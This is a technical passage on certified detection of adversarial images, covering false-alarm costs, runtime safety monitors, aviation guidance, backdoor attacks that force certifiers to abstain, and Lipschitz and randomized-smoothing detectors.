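Rare attacks hardly change the choice if the errors they cause are only as harmful as ordinary ones, but an attacker usually wants an error that does damage. Suppose that 1% of inputs are attacked and that an ordinary silent error is no worse than a fallback. HiCert at τ = 0.8 is then still better than one-mask agreement if a successful attack is worse than about 110 fallbacks. This is surely true at a checkpoint where a successful attack means missing a revolver and a fallback means opening a bag.

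If the attacker picks only uncertified images, the break-even ratios go back to those in the first row, whatever the share of attacked inputs.

### Several photographs of one object

Zhou and colleagues suggest taking several quick shots of an object because HiCert warns about some images but not about other, very similar ones. They have not tested this or said how to combine the results.

The rule for combining results from several photographs makes a large difference. In one example, the classifier labels three photographs correctly, and each has a 48.6% chance of a false alarm. We assume at first that the alarms are independent. The system accepts a label only if the photographs without a warning agree on it.

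| The system accepts the label if | Combined false alarm rate | An attack must fail if |
|---|---|---|
| all three photographs are silent | 86.4% | at least one unpatched original is certified |
| at least two are silent | 47.9% | at least two unpatched originals are certified |
| at least one is silent | 11.5% | all three unpatched originals are certified |

A majority vote barely helps, because the rate for one photograph is already close to one half. At τ = 0.9, where that rate is 83.4%, voting would raise it to about 93%. Accepting any photograph that triggers no warning removes most false alarms, but gives the attacker three chances. If 6.2% of originals are uncertified and the three photographs are independent, the chance that at least one is uncertified rises to 17.5%.

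However, photographs taken in quick succession are not independent. A mask that hides the digit distinguishing 50 from 100 in one photograph will probably hide it in the next. If successive photographs always gave the same result, all three rules would leave the false alarm rate at 48.6% and the uncertified share at 6.2%.

Repeated shots should help most when a copy's confidence is close to the threshold, so that a small camera movement can lift it from, say, 0.79 to 0.81. Nobody has published how many of HiCert's false alarms are of this kind. A test would need several photographs of each object, but the similar images that Zhou and colleagues mention are only from the same class.

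### From errors in a label to accidents

The cost calculation treats each photograph separately, but one warning can affect everything a vehicle does afterwards. Engineers who build runtime monitors, which check a machine-learning component while it operates, have a way to measure this. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, assign two scores to what follows from a prediction. The safety return R^S adds up how safe the later states of the system are, and the mission return R^M adds up its progress with its task. Let f be the model, m the monitor and f* a model that is always right. Averaged over inputs, the three measures are:

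- **Safety Gain** = R^S(f with m) − R^S(f)
- **Residual Hazard** = R^S(f*) − R^S(f with m)
- **Availability Cost** = R^M(f) − R^M(f with m)

In the simplest version, an input counts as unsafe if the model is wrong and the monitor does not warn, and as a lost task if the model is right and the monitor warns. The ImageNet shares give both counts for HiCert per hundred benign inputs.

| Detector | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost |
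|---|---|---|---|
| One-mask agreement | 10.9 | 6.6 | 13.2 |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 16.5 | 1.1 | 40.1 |
| HiCert, τ = 0.9 | 17.3 | 0.2 | 68.8 |
| Trivial detector | 17.5 | 0.0 | 82.5 |

Guerin and colleagues show that the simple version can be misleading. In a driving simulator, they had a pedestrian step out from between parked cars, and in 53 runs they disturbed the camera image with smoke, sun flare, noise and other faults. A monitor checked the image's contrast and whether detected objects appeared too suddenly. Any alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run.

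The monitor looked good when scored by errors in single frames, with a Safety Gain of 0.187, a Residual Hazard of 0.060 and an Availability Cost of 0.065. When the same monitor was scored by collisions and driving time, it prevented half of the accidents that would have ended about 15% of the runs, but availability fell by 80%. Availability fell this far because a single alarm ends the journey, so even a low rate of false alarms per frame cuts short many drives.

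HiCert's false-alarm rate is already high for a single sign. If false alarms on road signs were independent, a car that stopped permanently at the first false alarm would have about a 0.3% chance of getting past ten correctly read signs.

False alarms can also reduce safety. In another experiment, a drone that had lost its position had to choose a landing place from an aerial image, and a monitor rejected places that seemed to contain roads or buildings. If no place remained, the drone stopped its motors and opened a parachute where it was. The monitor's Safety Gain was 0.805 when measured by the unsafe places it rejected, but 0.108 when measured by where the drone landed. The second gain was lower because rejecting a good place sometimes left only worse ones, and it was negative on some images.

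The trivial detector, which warns on every input, makes a system safe only if the fallback is safe. This condition is missing from a common view of the detector. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), for example, describes a neural network as safe, though it performs badly, if its monitor lets no input through without a warning. The network can then do no harm, but the fallback still can if it stops a vehicle on a motorway or drops a drone onto a road.

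Guerin and colleagues make a related objection that coverage and selective risk, the measures used in selective classification, can describe the harm from wrongly accepting a label but not from wrongly rejecting one. The calculation above has the same gap unless F includes the accidents that the fallback causes. That part of F is close to zero for a second factor at a door, but it may be most of F for a stop in traffic.

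### What aviation guidance covers

Regulators also treat the fallback as part of the system. Lorenz and colleagues report that the European Union's AI rules, then still a proposal, called for a fallback to human operation where a system's reliability could not be guaranteed.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal, NPA 2025-07, is meant to maintain the current level of safety. EASA opened it to three months of consultation and planned a second proposal for 2026, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025).

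EASA's guidelines include sections on human-AI teaming and on the operational design domain, the conditions under which a component is supposed to work, such as weather, place and time of day. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses the domain to distinguish kinds of monitor for a system that finds the runway during landing. One kind checks that the conditions are within the domain, and another checks that the image resembles the training data. A third looks for signs that the model is about to fail, whatever the conditions.

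The distinction between monitoring the domain and monitoring the model matters because a sign with a sticker on it can meet every condition of the domain on a clear day, on a road the developer has approved. A monitor that checks only those conditions will let the sign through. HiCert uses the model's labels and confidences, so it belongs with the monitors that watch the model. It doesn't replace the monitors that check the domain, because a certified ratio measured in daylight may not hold in fog.

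The aim of maintaining the current level of safety applies to the whole aircraft or vehicle. To show that a guarded classifier meets this aim, a developer would need figures that include what happens after each warning, like Guerin and colleagues' accident counts. A high certified ratio would support only one step of that argument.

### Attackers who want the warning

An attacker who wants to shut down a checkpoint or exhaust a team of reviewers can try to trigger warnings instead of avoiding them. HiCert's guarantee does not cover this, and a sticker that only confuses the classifier may be enough to trigger one.

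Lorenz and colleagues were the first to study such attacks on certifiers. The systems they consider run the certifier on each live input and use the fallback whenever the certifier fails to prove that small changes to the pixels cannot change the label. Their attacker plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the model learns in training and a visible trigger later activates. The trigger is a white 4-by-4-pixel square in the top left corner. The attack succeeds if the proof fails, even when the label is correct.

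They tested two ways of planting the backdoor. In one, the attacker trains the model, as a dishonest supplier could, and adds a term to the training objective that rewards failed proofs on images with the square. In the other, the attacker only adds images to the training data, each with the square and a random label. The model cannot learn a stable answer for such images, so its confidence on them stays low and the certifier finds no label clearly ahead of the others.

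When the attacker controlled training, the attack on handwritten digits was nearly perfect. For pixel changes of up to 5% of the full range, the certifier still approved 94.1% of clean digits but none of those with the square. The model classified 98.6% of the digits with the square correctly, so the problem could not be detected from its accuracy. The certified share of these digits was 95 percentage points lower than with an untampered model.

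Poisoned data alone worked almost as well in some settings. In a test with smaller pixel changes and ordinary training, adding poisoned images equal to 0.5% of the clean data reduced the certified share of digits with the square from 88.3% to 8.9%, and 1% reduced it to 3.5%. On German road signs, with training designed to help the certifier, 1% reduced it from 83.0% to 40.8%, while clean signs lost only about a point. The attack failed in one case, where that kind of training allowed for the largest pixel changes and the certifier still approved 93.6% of digits with the square. Lorenz and colleagues suspect that such training makes the model strongly favor one label even when the input doesn't justify it.

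Existing defences against backdoors did little. One removes neurons that are inactive on clean data. After it removed three quarters of the neurons in one layer, the certifier approved 38.0% of digits with the square, compared with 90.8% of clean ones. Two others didn't find the backdoor. They look for a trigger that pushes inputs towards one particular label, and this one doesn't.

These experiments did not include patch detectors, but the poisoning should also work against HiCert. Random labels lower the model's confidence on images with the trigger, and low confidence makes HiCert warn. PatchGuard++ would ignore many of the same copies, so an attacker would find it harder to cause a large number of warnings.

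Lorenz and colleagues describe what such an attack could do. Stickers on road signs could force every passing car of one make to hand control back to its driver. In an app store, an attacker could hide the trigger in a popular code library, so that thousands of harmless updates go to manual review and overwhelm the reviewers.

Their main practical advice is that the fallback must be able to handle the full load, not only the load that tests on clean data suggest. If an attacker makes every input trigger a warning, the load on the fallback rises about 125-fold with PatchGuard++ at τ = 0.8, fourfold with one-mask agreement, and less than twofold with HiCert at τ = 0.8. An operator who has hired enough reviewers for HiCert's false alarms therefore already has more than half the reviewers needed for the full load. But a surge would be harder to notice with HiCert, because its fallback is normally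 busy.

A platform that must keep enough reviewers for every image loses much of the reason for using a classifier, which then saves money only when some reviewers can do other work on quiet days. Lorenz and colleagues therefore also ask for guarantees on how often an attacker can force a system to abstain. CrossCert's unwavering certificates give such a guarantee for patches. For 39.5% of ImageNet images, they certify that no allowed patch covering 2% of the image can cause a warning. An attacker who picks images at random could then send at most about 60% of them to the fallback, and the operator could plan for that share.

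## The same trade-off under small changes to the whole input

The patch certificates described so far depend on a masked copy that hides the patch. If an attacker can change every pixel slightly, no such copy exists, because a mask that hid the whole change would hide the whole image. A proof against this attack must instead show that a small change to the input cannot change the classifier's scores by much.

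Zhang and colleagues measure the size of such an attack by scaling pixel values to run from 0 to 1, squaring the change in each value, adding up the squares and taking the square root. This distance may not exceed a budget ε. On a CIFAR-10 image, ε = 0.3 allows a change of about 77 steps out of 255 in a single colour value, or about 1.4 steps in all 3,072 values at once. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many values, so the same budget spread evenly allows a change of only 0.2 steps in each.

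### Why an attacked image lands near the boundary

The margin m(x) of an image is the classifier's highest score minus its second-highest. It is zero on the decision boundary, where two labels tie. The Lipschitz constant L limits how fast the scores can change. If s(x) is the list of scores for x, then for any two images

‖s(x′) − s(x)‖ ≤ L ‖x′ − x‖.

Suppose an attacker changes x into x′, at a distance of at most ε, and the label changes from A to B.

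1. On x, A leads B by at least m(x). On x′, B leads A by at least m(x′).
2. The gap between the two scores has therefore shifted by at least m(x) + m(x′).
3. If one score falls by a and the other rises by b, the gap shifts by a + b, which is at most √2 times √(a² + b²). The whole list of scores has moved at least √(a² + b²).
4. The list can have moved at most Lε.

Hence m(x) + m(x′) ≤ √2 L ε.

For a live input, the original image's margin is unknown, but it cannot be negative. So every attacked image whose label has changed has a margin of at most √2 L ε, and a detector that warns about all inputs with margins up to that threshold will catch it.

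With L = 1 and ε = 0.3, the threshold is 0.424. If the classifier scores a clean sign 0.70 for "50" and 0.50 for "80", the margin is 0.20. An attack that changes the label to "80" can give "80" a lead of at most 0.424 − 0.20 = 0.224, which is below the threshold, so the detector warns. It also warns about the clean sign, which is a false alarm. A sign with a margin of 0.60 triggers no warning, and no attack within the budget can change its label, because 0.60 exceeds 0.424.

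### A detector that misses no change of label

The threshold is useful only if L is known and small. SortNet is a network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 by construction. With this bound on CIFAR-10, the detector catches every label change within the budget without flagging every clean image. Its false alarm rate, measured over all clean images, is 10.5% at ε = 0.1, 31.5% at 0.3, 58.5% at 0.5 and 95.0% at 1.0.

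Zhang and colleagues compare these rates with those of an older rule, which warns when the certified radius, the distance within which the label provably cannot change, is below ε. On SortNet that rule has a false alarm rate of 59.0% at ε = 0.3, nearly twice as high. But the certified radius is m(x)/(√2 L), so the two rules are the same inequality and should give the same warnings on the same network and images. The difference must come from something other than the lemma. (The paper's discussion also credits the fully certified detector with 35–41% false alarms at ε = 0.5. In its table, those figures belong to two detectors without a full guarantee.)

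Because the rules coincide, a live image that triggers no warning is certified. If the margin exceeds the threshold, every image within ε has the same label, including the original. Unlike with HiCert, a downstream task can rely on this guarantee without knowing how common attacks are.

Zhang and colleagues use the rival definition of certified detection, so their certificate guarantees an unchanged label, not a correct one. Their detector is therefore not warning-complete in the sense needed for a car.

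### Certificates against warnings

The full threshold protects every image, but a developer could choose a lower one. Zhang and colleagues do not describe this version, but it follows from their lemma. If the threshold is √2 L t, with t smaller than ε, an attack on x must still trigger a warning when m(x) is at least √2 L (ε − t). Only images that meet this condition are certified.

The published false alarm rates show what this would do on SortNet for a budget of ε = 0.6.

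| t | Clean images with a warning | Clean images certified against changes up to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5% | 41.5% |
| 0.3 | 31.5% | 68.5% |
| 0.5 | 58.5% | 89.5% |
| 0.6 | between 58.5% and 95.0% | 100% |

Raising t increases both the number of certificates and the number of false alarms, as raising τ does in HiCert. When t = 0.3, which is half the attack budget, the images without a warning are exactly the certified ones. Their labels have to withstand attacks of only half the budget, which is the same factor of two as in Tramèr's theorem.

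An attacker can also force warnings with small changes to the whole input. A change of size ε can lower a margin by up to √2 L ε, so an image is guaranteed to avoid a warning under attack only if its clean margin is more than twice the full threshold. At ε = 0.5, the complete detector passes 41.5% of clean images, but only the 5.0% that would also pass at ε = 1.0 are safe from forced warnings.

### Classifiers with no known limit

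For standard pretrained classifiers, nobody can compute the exact Lipschitz constant, and the available bounds are too loose to use. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate it separately for each input. They distinguish three levels of protection:

- **Fully certified:** A valid bound on L is known, so the detector catches every change of label within ε.
- **Conditionally certified:** The detector uses an estimate, and the proof covers only those attacked images for which the estimate is large enough.
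- **Empirical:** The detector warned about the attacked image in the experiment, but the condition for a proof did not hold.

The simpler of the two detectors attacks the live input, taking up to ten steps within distance ε and stopping if the label changes. Let m be the lead of the input's original label before the attack, and m′ the lead of the same label afterwards, which is negative if another label now scores higher. The detector estimates √2 L ε as m − m′ and warns if m + m′ is no larger than that estimate. The m cancels, leaving m′ ≤ 0, so the detector warns exactly when its own attack reaches or crosses the decision boundary.

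This makes sense because an attacked image has its original within distance ε, and the original has a different label. A perfect search would never miss an attack, though a ten-step search may miss some. False alarms occur because the detector warns about every clean image whose label it manages to change. The second detector also moves from the input to a nearby local maximum of the margin and uses that point in its estimate.

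On CIFAR-10 with VGG16, an older image network, both detectors caught every image altered by the main test attack at budgets from 0.05 to 0.5, and at least 98.8% of those altered by three other attacks. According to the paper's summary, 62–82% of attacked images were both caught and certified. On ImageNet, the second detector caught at least 98.8% and certified 63–80%.

These shares are not comparable with HiCert's certified ratio, because each certificate here applies to a single attacked image. The certificate's condition can hold only if the detector's search has already changed that image's label. Checking the condition also requires the margin of the clean original, which is available in the experiments but not in a car.

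The certified share also depends on the attack. When Zhang and colleagues used an attack designed to give the false label the largest possible margin, the certified share on CIFAR-10 fell to between 3% and 30.5%. No attack can lower a certified ratio in this way. Both detectors still caught every attacked CIFAR-10 image, and on ImageNet at most 2.8% of attempts changed the label without triggering a warning. But the attack did not directly target the detectors' ten-step search, so a better-informed attacker might evade them more often.

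Searching from several starting points gives a larger estimate of L. On CIFAR-10, this raised the certified share under the main attack from 62.4% to 87.0% for the second detector at ε = 0.05, and added one point to the false alarm rate. At ε = 0.3 it added 7.3 points, the largest increase reported. Even with a single search, the simpler detector takes 0.19 seconds for an ImageNet photograph, well above the tens of milliseconds that Zhang and colleagues allow for driving.

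### What training can change

The next table gives the second detector's false alarm rates. The adversarial training column is for a classifier trained on images attacked with a budget of 0.5.

| ε | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29.9% | 7.6% | 9.4% | 3.6% |
| 0.3 | 75.8% | 20.0% | 23.7% | 8.2% |
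| 0.5 | 93.6% | 32.2% | 32.8% | 15.4% |

With ordinary training, the detector is close to trivial on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.5, mainly because of the classifier. The margin-maximising attack changed 98.5% of the classifier's labels at that budget, so a detector that warns about every label the attack can change has to warn about nearly all of them.

Adversarial training pushes clean images away from the boundary, and the false alarm rate fell from 93.6% to 32.2%. The second detector still caught at least 99% of attacks, but the simpler one caught only 92.0% at ε = 0.05. The ImageNet rates look better partly because the same ε allows a much smaller change to each pixel.

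The outcome also depends on how the attack is measured. Zhang and colleagues limited the largest change an attack could make to any single input value, again on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training. With that limit set to 2/255, the second detector caught every attack but raised false alarms on 90.5% of clean images.

### A guarantee about the warnings

A detector can also offer the opposite guarantee, that every input it flags is adversarial. Zhang and colleagues place the Certifiable Taboo Trap in this category. *Towards Certifiable Adversarial Sample Detection* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposes this detector, but its summary instead describes certifiable detection of adversarial inputs of certain sizes, given an assumption.

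A guarantee that every flagged input is adversarial means that no clean input triggers a warning, but attacks may still pass, because even a detector that never warns meets this guarantee.

The guarantee suits systems where a warning has serious consequences, such as locking a user's account. It is of little use in a car, which needs a guarantee about inputs that raise no warning. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the Taboo Trap caught only 16.6% or 24.3% of one kind of weak attack on CIFAR-10, depending on its settings. It also flagged 3.0% or 6.4% of clean images, so the guarantee did not strictly hold in practice.

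### Abstention in randomized smoothing

Another way to limit how fast the output changes is to add noise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, make many copies of an input, add random Gaussian noise to each, and return the label that the classifier gives most often. Let σ be the noise level, p_A the probability of the most common label and p_B that of the runner-up. The majority label cannot change within the distance

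R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard normal curve. With σ = 0.25, a label with 90% of the votes against 10% is safe up to a distance of 0.32. The formula is again a margin divided by a rate of change, because the noise limits how fast the converted probabilities can move, whatever the classifier.

The system can only estimate these probabilities from a sample of noisy copies, so it abstains if the vote is too close. With 100 copies and an allowed error chance of 0.1%, it needs a vote of at least 67 to 33. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues found that it abstained on 12% of inputs with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. These abstentions result from too small a sample, not a suspected attack. Using more copies removes most of them without weakening the guarantee, but more computing doesn't remove HiCert's false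 alarms.

Within the distance R, the right label keeps its majority, but an attacker can shrink that majority to just over half, which brings back a high rate of abstention. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller distance within which the lead stays large, which would serve the same purpose as CrossCert's unwavering certificates.

Abstentions can make a system look robust. If only wrong labels count as successful attacks, a system that always abstains has a perfect record. Cohen and colleagues prevent this by counting abstentions as failures in their certified accuracy, which is 49% on ImageNet for changes up to 0.5.

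Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) met the same problem in *Robust Privacy*. Their attacker queries a face classifier repeatedly and uses the changes in its labels to reconstruct a typical picture of someone in the training data. Smoothing cut the attack's success rate from 73% to 21% while accuracy stayed at 98.4%. The researchers made the system return a label every time, since refusals alone might otherwise have made the attack fail.

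Zhang and colleagues' own comparison includes a detector that is in effect trivial at larger values of ε. They built it from smoothing, using 512 noisy copies and σ = 0.25, and it warns when R is below ε. On ImageNet, from ε = 0.6 upwards, it caught 100% of attacks but also warned about roughly 100% of clean images. This happened because the sample was small. Even if all 512 copies agree, R cannot exceed about 0.55 at an error chance of 0.1%. With the 100,000 copies that Cohen and colleagues use for certification, R could reach about 0.95, but each image would take far longer.

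### How far the patch results carry over

Small changes to the whole input therefore create the same conflict between certificates and false alarms as patches do, and they also let an attacker force warnings. The argument about two photographs one patch apart applies equally to two correctly labelled clean images of different classes that are within ε of each other.

Such pairs are probably much rarer here because the budgets are small. Turning a 32-by-32-pixel square from black to white is a change of about 55 on this scale, while the ImageNet experiments stop at 1.0. Most of the false alarms in those experiments probably come from unstable classifiers rather than from images that really are alike, which would explain why adversarial training removes so many of them. By contrast, no training can help when a patch replaces the only digit that distinguishes two signs.

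By the same figures, these detectors are of limited use against patches. Zhang and colleagues say that their distance measure covers stickers on traffic signs. But to stay within a distance of 1.0, a sticker of 32 by 32 pixels could change the colour values it covers by only about 4.6 steps out of 255 on average, too faint for most people to see. An ordinary sticker would need an ε many times larger, and on SortNet the false alarm rate is already 95.0% at 1.0.
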